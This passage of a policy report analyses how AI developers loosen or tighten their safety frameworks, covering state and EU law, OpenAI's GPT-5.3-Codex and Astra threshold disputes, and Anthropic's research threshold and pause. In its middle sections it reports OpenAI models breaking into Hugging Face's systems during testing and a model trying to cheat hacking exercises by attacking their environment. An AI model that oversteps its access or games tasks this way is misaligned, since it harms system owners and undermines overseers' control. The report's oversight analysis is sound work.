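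Halden might also claim that the deletion was not material and publish no justification. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". But the claim would be hard to defend, because the deleted sentence provided the only outside check on a release. It would be easier to defend if Halden had kept the sentence and changed "confirms" to "reports".

Nobody can use the act to stop the change. Halden doesn't need the state's approval, and the act sets no standard for a good justification, so "we needed more flexibility" might be enough. Members of the public can't sue for the penalty. But if Halden lied, for example by writing that the laboratory's tests were unreliable while its own staff believed the results, the Attorney General could sue over the misleading statement, and an employee who knew the truth could report it.

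If Halden had instead kept the sentence and released the model anyway, it would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million, which it earns in a little over four hours. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a court might find more than one. Halden would probably still fear the lawsuit more than the fine, since state lawyers could ask to read its internal messages. It avoids the charge of breaking its own framework by deleting the sentence before the release, and then only has to publish an explanation.

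That explanation is still useful. Anthropic's 2024 change log left out its broader competitor clause, and OpenAI's 2025 log left out the end of its promised audits. If SB 53 had covered those documents at the time, both companies would have had to justify any of the omitted changes that were material. The act requires a company to announce a change and give reasons, but not to replace a lost protection with an equally strong one.

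### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and 30-day rule for changes as California's.

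The two laws differ in ways that could affect how developers revise their frameworks. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase California's act omits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That office could decide how much detail is enough, so a developer that replaced a precise safeguard with a vague one might have to answer to a regulator. New York also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

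New York's legislators also weakened their first version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They removed a requirement for outside audits too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

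In Europe, the binding law is the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the Act's safety requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to creating a safety framework, following it, keeping it up to date and notifying the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code itself creates no binding obligations. A company can comply in another way, but it must still satisfy the Act.

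The Commission has stronger powers than either state. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says it can demand information, get access to a model and have it recalled. A company that weakened its framework could therefore lose the European market for a model if the Commission found that it no longer met the AI Act. The enforcement powers are very new, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says they will not apply to older models until 2027.

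| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enforcement from August 2, 2026 for new models, and from 2027 for older ones |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Signatories update the framework and keep the AI Office informed |
| Who enforces it | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General, with a new office to write rules | European Commission, through the AI Office |
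| Main sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Measures that include recalling a model |

### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. By November 2026, Congress had not replaced the state laws with a federal regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite the federal opposition.

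SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, so Congress could easily displace it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a Pentagon contract barred a company from disclosing certain test results, the company might not have to include them in its published reports.

Anthropic wants a national standard, but argues in a policy proposal that Congress should not override state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures. A weaker federal law that overrode the states could leave companies free to drop promises that California law now requires them to keep or explain.

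### Two documents at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for legal compliance and kept their older policy. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and in Europe it uses the same document as the public summary of a fuller one. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and will use the Preparedness Framework where its own practices go further.

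Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It wrote that the framework would be its document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its commitments lists what each covers.

| Document | Dangers covered | Main rules or contents | Named by the company for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
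| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Yes |
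| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Risk Reports; delays in some situations that depend on rivals | No |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation | Tiers of capability; an approach to safeguards, security and incidents | Yes |

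The legally required documents cover more kinds of danger than the voluntary ones. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, for example, but its compliance framework assesses both.

OpenAI's legal document is weaker on what must happen when a model becomes dangerous. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely follows the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but OpenAI attaches no particular safeguard to that tier and does not repeat the promise to halt development. The document says a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development". This may imply that OpenAI would not approve a riskier model, but it is a much less direct commitment.

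The document also covers fewer models. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input.

However, the legal document is sometimes stricter on procedure than OpenAI's voluntary one. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. It promises a change log with justifications within 30 days of any material update. It also presents these updates to the nonprofit's safety committee but doesn't give the committee a vote on them.

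### Whether the voluntary policies have any legal force

SB 53 is most naturally read as letting California penalise a company for breaking the document it has named for the act, but not the other one, though this is open to argument. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit. No provision expressly lets a company with two such documents choose which one counts. Critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

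OpenAI could answer that it has clearly designated one document, and that the other sets a much higher bar for severe harm than the act does. The argument is reasonable, and a court might well accept it.

The ban on misleading statements may reach further than the duty to comply, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that a model had met every requirement of the Preparedness Framework when its staff knew it had not, the Attorney General could sue over the announcement even if the framework were voluntary. The ban would not stop OpenAI from changing the framework, but it makes it riskier to leave a promise in place, ignore it and claim to be honouring it.

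### A floor under promises, or a reason to promise less

Supporters see these laws as setting a minimum standard. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure that responsible developers' existing transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Brookings says that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do and so puts competitors on equal terms. On this view, a careful developer loses less by keeping its promises because its rivals must publish and follow frameworks too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

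The legal minimum is real, but lower than these descriptions suggest. A large developer in California must now have a framework, cover all ten subjects and follow what it has written, but it can still rewrite its safeguards. Two months after praising the law, Anthropic used version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to end its pause commitment. It publicly explained why, but it was unclear whether SB 53 required this, because Anthropic had named a different document as its framework under the law.

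The opposite worry is that the law gives companies a reason to promise less in the text a state can enforce. If Halden promises to block 95 of 100 attacks and blocks 88, the Attorney General needs only those two numbers to prove a violation. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards, she would have to prove they were inappropriate, probably against the company's own experts, so any competent lawyer would advise Halden to choose the second wording.

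OpenAI's legal document, with its "appropriate" mitigations and "acceptable" risk, looks much like what such a lawyer would write. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had already written in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, before SB 53 was law, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. OpenAI also has ordinary reasons for a separate document. It has to satisfy regulators in California and Europe, who use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and it wants to keep experimenting with its own policy.

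The missing halt at Critical is harder to explain this way. OpenAI could have copied its promise to halt into its legal document, where breaking it would have carried a penalty, but left it only in the document it regards as voluntary. Anthropic likewise kept its promises to delay for safety in its voluntary policy. Neither company has said it did this to avoid liability, but as a result, the promises most likely to cost them money would be the hardest for a state to enforce.

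The two readings are compatible. The laws have made it harder for companies to say nothing or to ignore what they say, and they have probably also made precise promises less attractive. Which effect matters more depends on how much detail regulators demand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail as a choice California still has to make. It defends the act as a way to gather evidence while letting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices. Their expertise is a good reason to begin with companies' own rules, but the law then protects the public only as well as those rules do.

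California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that the state, rather than the companies, would set. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down. Newsom has also signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. If the legislature adopted the standards, a developer could still delete a safeguard from its own framework, but would have to keep it in practice if the state required it.

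## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Until a state sets its own safeguards, developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed their frameworks. Judging fairly is hardest when a model has just reached a threshold. OpenAI faced this situation twice in 2026, with a coding model in February and Astra in August. Anthropic faced it in November, when it told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

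### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 edition calls for safeguards against misalignment at that rating, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

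OpenAI answered that the framework didn't require the extra safeguards for this model. In the safety report released with the model, it said they apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the report had clarified what the company intended.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about any model that is good at breaking into computers but may not be able to work alone for long.

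| A model rated High for cybersecurity | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can work alone for long periods | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Cannot work alone for long periods | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| Tests leave it unclear | Safeguards required | OpenAI decides |

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule reasonably well, since a model that cannot sustain a long plan is less likely to get past the company's monitoring. But this reading adds a condition to the rule, and OpenAI published that condition together with the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

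GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row of the table because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project doubted this conclusion because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. By contrast, when Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it applied the stronger safeguards.

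If the Midas Project read the rule correctly, this was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, because OpenAI kept the rule's wording but interpreted it to exclude the first model it should have covered. The critics have the better argument about the text, but outsiders would need to see OpenAI's internal tests to know whether the missing safeguards would have mattered.

The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had not yet written its separate framework for that law; it published the framework in May. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little: a company may choose and change its own plan, but must not violate it or lie about it. OpenAI could easily have amended the sentence before the release and published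 a justification.

The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. No lawsuit, penalty or ruling appears to have become public by early December, so the meaning of the disputed rule remains unsettled.

Five months after the release, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The incident shows that the danger behind the disputed rule was real, though it involved different models and so doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe. In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement depends on general capability and access to tools, with no separate condition about autonomy.

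### Astra and the order to halt

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It requires these safeguards whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had expected to specify them in an update before any model reached the threshold, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
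|---|---|
| July | Disclosed the Hugging Face breach, after which it paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused some work on the model |
| August 18 | Said its largest planned training run was on hold and that it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
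| Soon afterwards | Released Astra |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent. By August 18, many Astra workloads were still on hold, but others had met the new standard and were running.

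One defense OpenAI could offer is that the order to halt applies to a model that has *reached* the threshold, and in early August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have. But OpenAI treated the rule as relevant. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework said "halt", and slowing down is a weaker response.

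The better defence is that the halt was supposed to last only until OpenAI specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI announced a set of controls alongside the finding. It had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, but it had been strengthening its research systems since the Hugging Face incident, so the controls may not have been improvised. They probably don't count as the missing Critical standard, though, because OpenAI had said it would put that standard in an updated framework, where outsiders could have read it before it had to be applied to a model.

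The dates are also convenient for OpenAI. It designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so officially it never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and the order to halt never had to take effect. But it had restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days earlier. A developer that decides both when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient can always make the two dates coincide, even unintentionally.

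The two-week training pause is weaker evidence about the rule than it first appears, because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it had ended by then, it began by August 4, before the company announced its finding about Astra. The threshold finding therefore prompted the extra controls on Astra, not the pause.

OpenAI still deserves some credit for its response to the finding. In February it had a doubt about autonomy but decided to release GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards. In August it held work back simply because it could not rule out danger, and it told the public the next day. The written threshold probably helped, since it gave staff a definite result to report and established in writing that stopping was the right response.

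### What the Astra delay cost, and whether the safeguards were enough

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. In September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair their own systems. OpenAI also warned users that its monitors might mistakenly stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security.

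The delay could also have caused OpenAI to lose ground to competitors. Anthropic said on August 14 that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, the day OpenAI cleared Astra for release, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for a new model. But the same day, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after incidents it had disclosed in July. OpenAI therefore probably lost less ground than it seemed to in August.

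OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of them, and Astra never did.

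The refusal rate is a big improvement but would not be enough on its own. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 59 percent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for abuse, applies stricter rules to high-risk accounts and restricts the most advanced cyber work to approved testers. The important question is how much these layers reduce the remaining risk, and the framework sets no maximum for how much risk may remain.

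OpenAI had apparently not published a new edition of the framework by early December, more than three months after announcing the revision. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release, but does not set new thresholds. When the new edition appears, OpenAI will have written its standard for Critical safeguards after deciding that Astra's were good enough, so it will be hard to tell whether the standard reflects what such a model needs or what Astra happened to have.

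### Anthropic's finding about AI research

Anthropic meets its threshold for automated AI research if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. This applies even if the company has no model that could replace its researchers.

Anthropic reached its finding publicly over fifteen days, in successive versions of the prospectus for its share sale. In the first, on October 26, it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress",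 not on what it had observed in existing models.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, to approved organisations. Anthropic said in the system card that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This doesn't contradict the prospectus, because the system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where Anthropic's research is heading, and the policy allows the company to act on an expectation.

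It is also sensible for a company to conclude early that it has reached a threshold, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research responsible is months old. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

METR had meanwhile spent eleven weeks studying the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, by METR's central estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

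A threshold at exactly double is hard to apply to numbers this uncertain. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private August figures to calculate that progress was then 1.97 times as fast as before. At that rate, Anthropic's progress in one year would be only about eleven days short of two years' worth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

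Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's decision not to count Mythos 5.2 as having met the threshold, and cited METR's estimates. His heading, "We Are Being Gaslit Here", is too harsh, because a company-wide doubling doesn't show that a particular model caused it. But he has reason to want a clearer account, since outsiders can't check how Anthropic drew that distinction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

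Anthropic has withdrawn its pause commitment, so meeting the threshold does not by itself require the company to stop anything. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from employees or AI systems. It also plans to do security research and run systematic alignment tests, and it must report on its progress.

Even these milder duties, compulsory outside review and Anthropic's promises to delay, depend partly on whether a *model* has passed the threshold. If Anthropic's overall pace has met the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear whether any of these duties applies yet. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

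The public learned of the finding from Anthropic's prospectus, a document in which US securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If Anthropic had not been selling shares that month, the public might have had to wait for the company's next report.

### The pause of November 30

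Less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was slowing down. Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, focused on the next model, whose training Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks. The two reports are compatible, because a model that starts training later will normally be released later.

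Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

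*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. If rivals are that close, Anthropic can hardly have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

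Holding back a release does little about the danger that the research threshold describes, because Anthropic's own staff can still use the model to speed up AI research. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a powerful model it had no plans to release. Delaying pretraining helps more, because staff will have no new model to use until January.

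Anthropic's other new measure is a voluntary limit on internal use. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use significantly more capable models this way. Two weeks is enough for some extra tests, but probably not for fixing a serious problem that they reveal.

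This was nonetheless a real sacrifice for a company that had just acquired public shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but a month later it slowed down alone.

### Stopping because of a rule, and stopping by choice

The finding of November 10 may well have influenced the delay, but no rule in Anthropic's policy clearly required one. OpenAI's response to Astra was closer to obeying a rule, though it followed the rule loosely. A pause of six weeks or two weeks gives safety staff the same time to work whether or not a rule requires it. But required and voluntary pauses differ in what outsiders can check and in what happens the next time.

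A rule is best tested when the company that wrote it disagrees with the result. If OpenAI's leaders already think that stopping is wise, they will stop with or without a framework, so Astra is weak evidence of how firmly the framework binds them. GPT-5.3-Codex is a better test because the framework's wording appeared to require extra safeguards that OpenAI thought unnecessary, and OpenAI followed its own judgement.

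In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects every leading developer to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count. A company that makes exceptions for harmless cases will need to recognise the harmful ones correctly under pressure, and nobody outside will know in advance whether it can.

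A written rule also lets other people argue about whether the company kept it. Critics can compare the word "halt" with the training OpenAI continued in August, and OpenAI has to explain the difference. When Anthropic starts pretraining in January, or decides to wait longer, the only standard will be whether Anthropic itself is satisfied. Critics might think it resumed too soon, but they could not point to a requirement it had failed to meet.

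The companies were also quicker to publicise a threshold finding than a voluntary pause. OpenAI announced the possible Critical rating within a day. It described its two-week training pause only on August 18, apparently after the pause had ended, and Anthropic's pause in riskier training became public weeks after it began. Anthropic did, however, announce the November delay while it was under way. Still, a company can more easily keep quiet about a decision that no published rule led anyone to expect.

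Choices depend more on circumstances. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. A company that is short of money, or whose shares fall whenever it delays a model, would find the same choice harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. He also thought OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause, so pressure from staff can make a company more willing to pause.

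It also matters who decides whether to delay a model. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Outside investors therefore can't easily replace Amodei for delaying a model, or make the company delay one.

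There are good arguments for leaving companies room to choose. OpenAI's framework did not require it to stop training after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet both companies paused work after such incidents. A fixed rule can also force a company into a costly halt over a danger that turns out to be small. Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew its pause commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still delayed a model in November while its competitors were racing ahead, so it evidently objected more to binding itself in advance than to pausing alone.

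But a developer can keep its rules and still use its discretion to do more than they require, so its judgement about unforeseen dangers is a poor reason to weaken them. OpenAI could have kept its order to halt at Critical and also paused after the breach. Anthropic could have kept a minimum requirement for the research threshold and still decided to wait longer in January.

Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but the people who would make that judgment run a company that depends on the opposite belief. He hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that he also wants government agencies to have the power to block the training or release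 of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That would subject every developer to something close to the rule Anthropic withdrew in February, and a company's board could not vote to remove it.

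## Whether the changes form a pattern, and what else could explain them

Developers have loosened many of their own rules since 2023 and tightened others. Listing only the loosened ones can make almost any company look as if it is dismantling its promises, so the table below includes both. The last five columns contain answers to the questions asked earlier about Halden's revision. A dash means the question doesn't apply because the change removed no protection.

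| Date | Change | Direction | Allows what the old rule forbade | Moves the decision to the developer | Came just before the rule would bind | Announced with reasons | Equal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (reported) | OpenAI: cap on returns to rise 20 percent a year | Looser | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI: drops ban on military use | Looser | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In part | No |
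| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: widens competitor clause | Looser | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feb 2025 | Google: drops weapons and surveillance pledges | Looser | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: new test for releasing High models | Mixed | Yes | In part | Unclear | Yes | In part |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: drops persuasion category | Looser | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: requires safeguards against misaligned models | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |
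| May 2025 | Anthropic: leaves some insiders out of its security standard | Looser | Yes | No | Yes | In part | No |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind: adds manipulation threshold | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: removes profit cap | Looser | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | In part |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: accepts state terms protecting nonprofit control | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |
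| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: reads misalignment rule as exempting GPT-5.3-Codex | Looser | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: withdraws pause commitment | Looser | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: introduces Risk Reports | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |
| Apr 2026 | Meta: "do not release" becomes "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Mixed | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | In part |
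| Apr 2026 | Anthropic: lets its Trust request outside reviews | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI: extends monitoring across training | Tighter | No | No | – | Yes | – |

Nine of these changes loosen a commitment, six tighten one and two are mixed. None of the nine came with a replacement of equal force, partly because a change with an equal replacement wouldn't count as loosening. Only two of the nine clearly came just before the old rule would have applied to a model.

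Huq and Ginsburg test for slow decay in a democracy by asking whether several protections weaken together. By that standard, the record is mixed. OpenAI dropped its profit cap and loosened much of its safety framework, but the nonprofit's control gained stronger legal protection. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, but then granted its Trust more power over outside reviews.

The changes follow a narrower pattern, in which most of the loosened rules would have made a company stop, refuse business or give up money, while most of the new ones require it to test, monitor or publish. The clearest exception is the protection for OpenAI's nonprofit, which two attorneys general had to negotiate.

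### Studies of many revisions at once

A table of well-known cases can't show how common loosening is. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, the companies had weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75 percent). This was true of 30 of 32 in OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and 56 of 60 in Anthropic's of February 2026, but in April 2026 Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

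The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, the weakened share would fall to about 48 percent. That is probably too generous, because a new promise to publish a report would count as much as a lost promise to stop training. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those cases, the 75 percent falls to 70 percent.

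Some of the coding is debatable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not meet its own safety standard, and in October 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu treats this as a weakening that was missing from the change log. But the new text required any interim measures to give the same level of assurance and kept a pause as a fallback, so another reader might call the change small.

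Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. This is awkward because Anthropic makes Claude and accounts for more of the weakened commitments than any other company. But leaving Anthropic out lowers the weakened share only to 67 percent.

The study also measured how well companies explained their changes. In the eight revisions that came with any explanation, readers could not have clearly identified 64 percent of the changes from the explanation alone. The figure was 70 percent for weakened commitments and 52 percent for strengthened ones. This gap may reflect a tendency to hide bad news, but it nearly disappears if a vague mention of the right topic counts as an announcement, when the figures fall to 33 and 30 percent. Companies usually named the subject of a loosened rule but did not say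 how the rule had changed. In 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but in the same edition it deleted the example of AI progress doubling from its 2020–2024 rate and referred only to acceleration from "historical rates".

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in the change logs. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, in which specialists each saw their own part of the problem and nobody saw the whole. The people who write a change log may likewise record only the changes they meant to make, which would leave gaps of every kind. The second is that a company wants to look stricter than it is, which would leave more gaps around the rules it loosened. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the difference between 70 and 52 percent better, but does not infer that anyone intended it. The difference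 is weak support for either explanation because it depends on how one treats vague mentions, on which the coders agreed least.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed words from its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps a public log of edits like these. The log is useful for catching particular changes, but it can't be used to work out what share of changes weaken a rule unless somebody also counts the clauses that stayed the same.

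### What scores and grades can add

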